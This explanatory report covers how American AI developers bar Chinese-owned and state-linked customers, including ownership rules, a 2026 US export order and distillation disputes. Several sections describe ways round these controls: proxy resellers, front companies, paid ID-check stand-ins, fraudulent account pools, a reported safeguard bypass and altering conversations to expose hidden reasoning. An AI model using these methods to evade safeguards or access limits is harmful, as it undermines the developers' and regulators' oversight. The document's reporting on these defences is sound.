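# How American AI Developers Bar Chinese-Controlled Companies and State-Linked Users from Their Models

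## What does it mean to bar someone from an AI model?

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. The American companies sell access to theirs in most of the world, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve users in mainland China. Anthropic also refuses companies in other countries if Chinese companies own more than half of them. Both close accounts they trace to the Chinese state, and both accuse Chinese competitors of training models on the answers of American ones.

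Barring someone from an AI model means refusing them an account, closing their existing one, or blocking their software from connecting to the model. The seller usually makes this decision alone, and can do so because of how these companies sell their models.

### Closed models and open-weight models

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and customers only send requests and receive answers. They can do this in three ways. The simplest is a chat app such as ChatGPT, where a person types on a website or phone. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), a paid connection through which their own software sends requests to the model. Each customer gets a secret key that identifies its account. The third way is to use another company's cloud.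 Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its Azure platform, and Google sells access to Anthropic's Claude on its cloud.

Every customer accepts terms of service, and these can give the seller broad power to cut off access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to follow its policy on supported regions, meaning the countries and territories whose users it agrees to serve. Customers must also answer reasonable requests to verify who they are, and they may not resell Claude without approval or use it to train competing models. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer has broken these rules, it may suspend access without liability for the customer's losses. It may also end the contract for any reason with thirty days' notice. A customer who objects must first try to settle the matter informally and then go to arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco. Anthropic's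 (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud contain the same limits on regions and on training competing models.

Governments can also order developers to refuse users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. The order applied to foreigners in general, whereas developers themselves set most of the restrictions aimed at Chinese companies and state users.

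A developer has none of this control over an open-weight model, whose parameters it publishes. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. The developer has no account to close and does not see the requests. Many Chinese developers publish their models this way. OpenAI has also published some smaller models, such as GPT-oss-20b, but keeps its strongest ones closed.

Access between the two countries is therefore unequal. An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, while a company in Shanghai cannot get an account with OpenAI or Anthropic. As of October 2026, the United States had no broad commercial ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Bills in Congress would forbid federal agencies and the Defense Department from using them. Such a law could bind American buyers but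 could not take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Four grounds for refusal

A developer may bar a customer because of where the customer is, who owns it, whom it works for, or what it does with the model's answers. These reasons are easy to confuse because all four can apply to the same Chinese company.

Location is the oldest ground for barring someone from a model. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and warns that access from anywhere else may lead to a blocked or suspended account. The list includes Taiwan, Afghanistan and Myanmar but not mainland China or Hong Kong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says the company also blocks customers who use a payment method from outside the listed places. The list doesn't depend on citizenship, so a French engineer on a work trip to Shanghai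 is outside the permitted area, while a Chinese student in Paris is inside it.

A bar based on ownership applies wherever the company operates. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a firm in Singapore loses access to Claude if a company headquartered in China owns more than half of it, even if all its staff work in Singapore.

A developer may also bar users because of whom they work for. In February 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of five hacking groups that it tied to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The groups had used its services to build malware and prepare phishing messages, among other things, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed suspected state-sponsored groups and state propaganda institutions among the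 users whose operations the company had disrupted. Hackers who work for a government do not register under its name, so such a ban depends on attribution, in which the developer judges who is behind an account from technical and other evidence.

The last ground for barring someone is how they use the model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting answers from Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and Anthropic describes it as a legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. It becomes unauthorised when the owner of the source model forbids it. The customer's nationality makes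 no difference, so a start-up in Texas that trained a competitor to Claude on Claude's answers would break the same clause.

Developers need more evidence for some grounds than for others. Anthropic can refuse a company because of its location or ownership without any sign that the company has done something wrong, so the rule covers a Chinese-owned maker of accounting software as well as a Chinese AI laboratory. Saying that a user works for an intelligence service, or has copied a model, is an accusation, and outsiders can ask for proof. The grounds also support one another. Anthropic gave the risk of distillation as one reason for its ownership rule, and in February 2026 it accused the three developers of breaking both its regional restrictions and its terms of service.

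### The cut-off of July 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and from the start did not offer it in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, Asia Times reported. Anthropic has also kept Claude out of mainland China. Chinese regulators restricted access too. In February 2023, they told technology companies, including Tencent and Ant Group, not to offer ChatGPT to the public, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Lu.

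For about a year and a half, OpenAI had a rule against Chinese users but enforced it unevenly. Many people in China still used its models. They opened accounts through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location by routing traffic through another country, and then obtained API keys. Developers told Lu that the API often worked from Chinese internet addresses even without a VPN, although the connection sometimes failed.

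That changed in the summer of 2024. In late June OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block them, and Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gave 9 July as the starting date. OpenAI's spokeswoman said only that it was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools* (2024) called the motive unclear. Lu suggests three possible motives: anger at Chinese hackers, worry that Chinese developers were using the answers to improve their own models, and a wish to get ahead of export rules then under discussion in Washington. OpenAI confirmed none of these in the statements that Lu and Bloomberg quote.

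The cut-off ended direct access through OpenAI, but eligible customers in China could still use its models through Microsoft. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers learned of the new policy, Microsoft published a guide in Chinese on how to move their work to Azure. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed in July that eligible customers in China would keep their access, as OODA Loop noted. In October Microsoft ended the service for individual developers in mainland China and told them that regulation required this, according to Yicai's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*, but it kept the service for enterprise customers. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* attributes the change to local regulatory requirements, which would make it a result of Chinese rules rather than American policy.

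Chinese developers including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu offered free help to customers who wanted to switch to their models, and Zhipu added 150 million free tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The programmers whose comments Lu read on social media doubted that Chinese models could replace OpenAI's right away. Within a year, DeepSeek had released a chatbot that matched leading American systems, apparently at a fraction of the cost.

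### The companies

Three American developers appear most often in the dispute. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. All three argue that distillation lets competitors reproduce advanced capabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

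On the Chinese side the companies range from young laboratories to some of the country's largest technology groups.

| Company | What it is | Models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI laboratory that became famous abroad in early 2025 | V3, R1 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing group | Qwen |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up | Kimi |
| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up | M2 |
| Z.AI | Developer also known as Zhipu | GLM |
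| StepFun | Shanghai start-up | Step |
| ByteDance | Internet group that created TikTok | Doubao |
| Xiaomi | Maker of phones and other electronics | MiMo |

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the first six of unauthorised distillation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises an article on the news site The Hacker News, lists Xiaomi among the seven.

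ByteDance and Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to get around Anthropic's restrictions (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). The claim is about access and does not imply that either company trained a model on Claude's answers.

### Safety contact

Safety contact is communication between AI companies about risks. One company might warn another of an incident, explain how it tests for a dangerous ability, or agree to a shared commitment. None of this requires one company to buy anything from the other, and Anthropic's commercial terms do not forbid its engineers from sending a warning to Alibaba.

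A commercial bar could still make it harder for companies to warn each other about safety problems. Companies that do business together have employees who know whom to call at the other company. Access to a model also helps in checking a warning. Researchers at Anthropic who find a trick that defeats a model's safeguards can try it right away on an open-weight Qwen model, but researchers at Alibaba who find one have no permitted account for testing it on Claude. And a company that has publicly accused another of fraud may hesitate to share information with it or to believe what it shares in return.

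Most of the cooperation that American companies and agencies now call for is about Chinese developers but excludes them. In February 2026, Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry, policymakers and "the global AI community" against the Chinese campaigns. The three agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers share what they know so they can spot such campaigns sooner.

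### Main events, July 2024 to October 2026

- 9 July 2024: OpenAI begins to block API traffic from mainland China and other unsupported places.
- 21 October 2024: Microsoft ends its Azure OpenAI service for individual developers in mainland China.
- Early 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- 4 September 2025: Anthropic announces its ownership rule.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation.
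- Mid-June 2026: The US Commerce Department blocks foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- Mid-June 2026: Anthropic accuses entities affiliated with Alibaba of a large distillation campaign, as reported in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).
- 1 July 2026: Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide.
- Early July 2026: News outlets report that Anthropic is closing the indirect routes by which Chinese companies reach Claude.
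- 8 September 2026: The NSA, CISA and the FBI publish their advisory on six Chinese developers.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic publishes a report on misuse of Claude, including state-linked operations and distillation.
- 1 October 2026: Two members of the House of Representatives introduce the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies.
- 12 October 2026: Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

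## Which companies does Anthropic's ownership rule shut out?

Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule bars majority-Chinese-owned companies even in countries Anthropic serves. Before then, a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary in such a country, and Anthropic said some were doing this.

### The rule and its cost

In its announcement, Anthropic prohibits organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not offer its products. The prohibition "includes" entities more than 50 per cent owned, directly or through one or more other companies, by companies headquartered in such places. China is the only unsupported country the announcement names. Companies in Russia, North Korea and Iran also had no commercial access, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, which carries reporting by the news agency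 AFP.

Anthropic's ownership rule took effect immediately and could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others. An Anthropic executive explained the policy to the Financial Times, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* reproduces part of that article. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms in China for 15 years, told AFP that no major US AI company had publicly imposed such a ban before.

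The rule also covers customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud, as both The Decoder and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported. Otherwise a barred company could have bought Claude from Google.

An unnamed Anthropic executive put the rule's effect on the company's revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and Anthropic understood that it would lose some business to rivals, according to *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025). The estimate is rough and comes from one person at a company that benefits from looking principled. Anthropic could afford the loss. In the same week, it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation and had more than 300,000 business customers.

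Cook expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest, because American providers already faced barriers in China and the affected groups were choosing Chinese technology anyway. If the executive's figure is about right, Chinese-owned companies were spending more on Claude than Cook implied.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a company controlled by an authoritarian state can face legal orders to share data or help intelligence services, and would find it hard to refuse wherever it operates and whatever its staff would prefer. The announcement cites no Chinese statute, but people who make this argument usually point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

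That law makes the risk credible, but it doesn't show how often Chinese agencies make such demands of subsidiaries abroad. A subsidiary could give the agencies Claude's answers, software it had built with them, or the use of its account, but not the model itself, because customers never receive the weights. An intelligence officer with a Singapore firm's API key could send requests in that firm's name, and Anthropic would see only an ordinary paying customer. The firm's own files matter less to the argument, since Beijing could demand those whether or not the firm used Claude.

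Anthropic also warned that subsidiaries could use Claude to develop applications that end up serving the Chinese military, but it gave no example. Some support for the worry comes from the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies that the US government links to the People's Liberation Army. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious". Even if the Pentagon is right about all three, the list is weak evidence about the many smaller Chinese-owned businesses that the rule also covers.

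The third reason is distillation, which here means training a model on Claude's answers. This takes a great many answers, and an account is the simplest way to get them. Events after September 2025 gave this reason more weight. In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If that is true, Alibaba had a strong interest in Claude's answers, and the ownership rule did not stop it from getting them.

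OpenAI provides a closer test because it accepts some Chinese-owned customers. In June 2026 it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported it to the US government. If those users were approved customers, the case would support Anthropic's view that a subsidiary's legitimate account can serve its parent's AI laboratory. If they had hidden who they were, an ownership rule would not have stopped them.

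Anthropic also wrote that Chinese-controlled companies could use its models to compete globally with technology companies from the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those American companies, so its concern is commercial as well as strategic. This concern helps explain why the rule is so broad, because a Chinese-owned software company can compete with American ones without any tie to an intelligence service.

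### Working out who owns a company

The percentage test is easy to apply when a company in Shenzhen owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore, but many corporate groups are more complicated. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 70 per cent of a holding company in London, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. Investors from supported regions own the rest of both companies.

One way to measure the Beijing company's stake in the Singapore firm is to multiply the two percentages:

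0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

The Beijing company has a claim on 42 per cent of the Singapore firm's profits through the London company. That is below the threshold, so the Singapore firm keeps its account.

The other way is to trace who controls each company. With 70 per cent of the votes, the Beijing company can normally choose the London company's directors. With 60 per cent, the London company can choose the Singapore firm's directors. The Beijing company therefore controls the whole 60 per cent stake, and Anthropic bars the Singapore firm.

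The announcement doesn't say whether to measure indirect ownership by following control through each company or by multiplying the stakes, but following control fits it better. Anthropic wrote the rule to catch companies "subject to control" from China, and its main worry is that someone in China could tell a subsidiary what to do. Multiplying the stakes would also make the rule easy to avoid. If a Beijing company owned 70 per cent of a holding company that owned 70 per cent of a Singapore firm, it would control both, but its multiplied stake in the Singapore firm would be only 49 per cent.

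Multiplication can also be the stricter method. Suppose the Beijing company owns 40 per cent of the Singapore firm directly, and 45 per cent of a holding company that owns the other 60 per cent. Multiplying gives 40 + (0.45 × 60), or 67 per cent, and the firm is barred. Under the majority-control method, only the direct 40 per cent counts, because the Beijing company owns less than half of the holding company.

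The percentage test doesn't bar a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a German company, because the Chinese stake is not "more than 50%". But Anthropic could still decide that the venture is under Chinese control if the Chinese partner appoints the chief executive or has the casting vote.

A large minority stake raises a similar problem, because the power it gives depends on who owns the rest of the company. A Chinese group with 40 per cent can win most shareholder votes if thousands of small investors hold the other shares and few of them vote. It has much less power if a single American investor owns the other 60 per cent.

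| Chinese stake in the firm | Multiplying the stakes | Following majority control |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent | 42 per cent: allowed | 60 per cent: barred |
| 40 per cent directly, plus 45 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent | 67 per cent: barred | 40 per cent: allowed |
| Exactly half of a joint venture | 50 per cent: allowed | 50 per cent: allowed |
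| 40 per cent, held directly | 40 per cent: allowed | 40 per cent: allowed |

The table covers only the percentage test. Anthropic could still bar any of the allowed firms if it found that their ownership put them under control from China.

The wording leaves other questions open:

- **People as owners.** The percentage test counts shares that "companies" own. A Singapore start-up that belongs entirely to two people living in Beijing may fall outside it.
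- **Several Chinese owners.** Three unrelated Chinese companies might each own 20 per cent of a firm. The plural "companies" suggests that Anthropic would add the stakes together, although the three owners may never act together.
- **Headquarters.** The test depends on where the owner has its headquarters, which can differ from where it is registered. This matters because the parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands but run from China. A Chinese start-up that moves its head office to Singapore is harder to classify.
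- **Votes and profits.** Some shares carry ten votes each and others none, so an investor can hold most of a company's votes with a small part of its capital.

A customer who disagrees with Anthropic about one of these points is in a weak position. The commercial terms contain no ownership percentage and instead incorporate Anthropic's policy on supported regions. They also state that the word "including" is "not limiting", which would help Anthropic treat the 50 per cent test as only one example of control. Courts often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, but the terms provide that neither side counts as the author. Anthropic can also end the contract without proving anything about ownership.

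The US Treasury's 50 per cent rule extends sanctions to any company in which sanctioned persons together own half or more, directly or indirectly. Indirect ownership counts when the stake at each level of the chain is half or more, even if multiplying the stakes gives a smaller figure. If the Beijing owners in these examples were under sanctions, the rule would cover both the Singapore firm with the 42 per cent stake and the evenly split joint venture.

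### Is ownership a good test?

Ownership is an imperfect guide to who can put pressure on a company. A European manufacturer with no Chinese shareholders may have factories, managers and most of its sales in China, which gives Chinese officials many ways to influence it. The percentage test doesn't measure that influence. A Portuguese hotel chain, however, would lose access to Claude if a Chinese investment company owned 55 per cent of it, even if the owner left its managers alone and just collected the dividends.

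Anthropic argues that a company's present behaviour does not matter, because the pressure could come later and the people running the company may be unable to resist it. This is a reasonable argument for being careful with a cloud provider or an AI laboratory. For the hotel chain, it depends on whether an intelligence service could get something from the account that it could not get more easily elsewhere. That is hard to rule out because Claude is a general-purpose model, and an account opened to answer guests' emails can also be used to write software.

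A fixed percentage is also easier to apply than a judgement about each customer. Company registers and annual reports often show who the majority owner is, whereas Anthropic would need to know a great deal about 300,000 businesses to sort the harmless Chinese-owned ones from the rest. The percentage also gives customers some certainty. The broader wording about control reduces that certainty, but without it a Chinese group could avoid the rule by selling just enough shares to cut its stake to 50 per cent.

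Anthropic could have been more selective by barring only companies on the Pentagon's list, or by selling Chinese-owned customers only its weaker models. It could also have admitted such companies after an inspection and monitored how they used the model. OpenAI's policy is close to this last option.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do

OpenAI restricts access mainly by location. Its list of supported countries and territories has no ownership test. Other clauses in its terms apply to customers of any nationality. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause that requires users to obey sanctions and export-control law.

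In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal. US law restricted access to a few of the newest models but did not generally ban selling AI services to Chinese companies, even those on the Pentagon's list.

OpenAI defended its policy by saying that it allows certain Chinese-owned companies to use its models in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. It added that a company's nationality or origin is not the only factor in its decisions, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). But OpenAI did not disclose the suspension of Alibaba-affiliated users until after the Financial Times contacted it, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*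 notes. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how closely OpenAI watches these customers.

Google told the newspaper that it offers its AI services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that prohibit distillation. It also said that geographical limits cannot prevent distillation on their own, because sophisticated actors get around them. Companies can get around an ownership rule too, by lying about who their shareholders are.

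Microsoft, which sells Claude through its Foundry service, requires a paid subscription with a billing account in a country where Anthropic offers the models. It warns that Anthropic's policy on supported regions may also apply, but it doesn't mention a limit on ownership. A Chinese-owned firm with a billing account in Singapore could therefore meet Microsoft's stated condition and still break Anthropic's ownership rule.

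| Seller | What decides access | Chinese-owned firm in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Location and ownership | Refused if Chinese companies own more than half |
| OpenAI | Location, then monitoring of use | Can become a customer |
| Google | Location and terms of use | Can become a customer |
| Microsoft, for Claude | Country of the billing account | Passes Microsoft's test but not Anthropic's |

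These differences limit what Anthropic can achieve alone. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary cannot buy Claude, it can look elsewhere for a comparable model, and until June 2026 it could apparently get one from OpenAI. Cook predicted that Anthropic's decision would raise the question of whether other developers should follow. Ten months later, OpenAI and Google had not adopted the same rule.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, wants to keep the most advanced models from China-based companies wherever they connect from. He sees export controls as the main tool for slowing China's progress in AI. A legal ban would apply to every American seller, so OpenAI and Google would no longer get a commercial advantage from Anthropic's restraint.

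### The government's order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models based on nationality rather than ownership. Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

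At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

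The order and the ownership rule apply to different people. The ownership rule allows a Chinese citizen who works for a German-owned company in Berlin to use Claude, but the order barred that person from using Fable 5. A Canadian professor in Boston could not use Fable 5 under the order either. An American citizen who works for Alibaba in Singapore is not a foreign national, so the order did not apply, but the ownership rule shuts out Alibaba.

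Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nationality was even harder to verify for business customers, since a company may connect Claude to an internal tool that hundreds of employees use, and their requests then reach Anthropic from one account. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including through automated systems.

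Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason, because applying the same standard to all frontier developers would halt nearly all their new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had also called for strong export controls when it announced its ownership rule, so it was objecting to the evidence and procedure in this case.

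Accounts of what prompted the order differ. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* linked it to a method that a well-known specialist in breaking safeguards had published on X on 10 June. Anthropic later said the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

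Anthropic tested other models on the same material, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. This suggests that barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep the ability from Chinese users, who could get it from Kimi, a Chinese model. The tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report, and the government may have worried that someone would find a more powerful one.

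The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

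Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass their safeguards, and computing power for official tests. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

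## How is the bar enforced, and does it hold?

The bar keeps people in China from signing up directly, but companies and ordinary programmers there still use Anthropic's Claude in large numbers. Anthropic checks customers when they open accounts, monitors their activity and closes accounts it believes break its rules. Resellers have found ways around each step. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, whose restrictions go furthest.

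### Checks on the customer

A new Claude customer needs a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). Anthropic also blocks payments from Chinese banks, The News International reported. The customer's internet address gives a rough location. These checks are inexpensive and automatic, but they only show where a phone, a card and a server are registered, so a user in Shanghai who connects through a VPN appears to be somewhere else.

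In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), it does so when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The check can show that a real person holds the account, but not who is using it a week later. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks for others.

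For business customers, Anthropic also needs to know who owns the company, but a front company can hide its owner. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company that doesn't disclose its parent and sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. An ownership check also misses employees who pay for Claude themselves, because the customer on record is then the employee.

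### Watching how accounts behave

Developers can rarely identify distillation from a single request. In February 2026 Anthropic published an example request that looks like an ordinary one for careful data analysis. It became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that share payment methods, send similar requests or are active in coordinated bursts. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities.

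Resellers make these patterns harder to see. Anthropic said that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude, and they replace banned accounts with new ones.

For this reason, Anthropic tries to trace a group of accounts to one organisation and act against them together. Even this may only interrupt the traffic. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the requests quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Closing a shared network can therefore affect several companies, but sharing also makes it harder to tell who sent a particular request.

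Monitoring is also limited because companies can buy Claude's answers from third parties. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic cannot stop such a purchase by closing the buyer's account.

Cloud partners are a further weak point because they bill their own customers and may accept a subsidiary that Anthropic would refuse. They also earn money from these sales, which gives them a reason not to check customers closely. Anthropic says it works with its partners to find and ban violators, and it shares technical signs of distillation with cloud providers and other AI developers.

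### The market in resold access

Chinese users call a proxy reseller a "transfer station". The reseller's server abroad receives a customer's request, passes it to Claude through an account the reseller controls, and returns the answer. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and doesn't need a VPN or a foreign card.

Qian found resellers offering Claude for as little as 10 per cent of the official price. Some share or resell subscriptions, and others use accounts bought with stolen cards. A reseller can also pass requests to a cheaper model while charging for Claude, or save its customers' conversations and sell them. Different people supply the accounts, run the servers and find customers. Banning one operator leaves the others in business, and Qian writes that a new service can appear within hours.

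The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market when they described proxy networks mainly as a tool of Chinese AI laboratories. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that her account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and Qian called the systematic sale of conversations unverified. Anthropic later said in its September report that resellers save and sell conversations. This supports her account, although Anthropic is a party to the dispute.

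Academic papers offer firmer evidence of how common resellers are. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 92 research projects that used language models through an API and had published their code. In 21 of them, the code included the address of at least one unofficial reseller. They followed those addresses to other projects and identified 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where access to the models is restricted, such as China.

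Chinese law does little to restrain the market. Resellers are supposed to register and pass a security assessment, but most small ones skip this without punishment, according to Qian. She adds that Beijing is not especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models.

### Ant Group and ByteDance

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies were also getting around the ban. Ant Group gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Other companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries' accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly not American or Chinese law.

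Each route exploited a different gap. Ant's entity was in a country that Anthropic serves, so only an ownership check would have excluded it. ByteDance's engineers were individual customers whose accounts did not have to name their employer. The companies on Azure dealt with Microsoft instead of Anthropic.

Anthropic responded by monitoring users more closely, including the time zones set on their computers, and by targeting transfer stations. A time zone is a useful clue when it doesn't match the location of the user's internet address. It can also mislead, because China and Singapore keep the same time and a Chinese engineer who moves to Singapore may never change the setting.

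The newspaper's findings show that the ownership rule had not kept out two of the best-known companies it was meant to cover. If they could use Claude for everyday programming, smaller, less well-known companies probably could too.

### Protecting Claude's reasoning

Anthropic has also tried to make Claude less useful to distillers who gain access to it. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this chain of thought is valuable training material for a competitor. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8 per cent. These results appear in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article about Anthropic's October announcement on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

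Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of the reasoning and encrypts the full version. During a long conversation, the customer's software receives the encrypted version, called a thinking block, and sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers had found they could make Claude reveal the hidden text by altering earlier parts of the conversation.

A feature called preserved thinking prevents this method from working. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API checks whether each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it discard the block and continue. At first, the check applied only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.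 On the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, it applies to every API account, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

On several recent models, a thinking block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. A distiller who loses an account therefore can't carry its stored reasoning over to a new, unlinked one. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones, because distillers might otherwise use the older models to get around the stronger safeguards.

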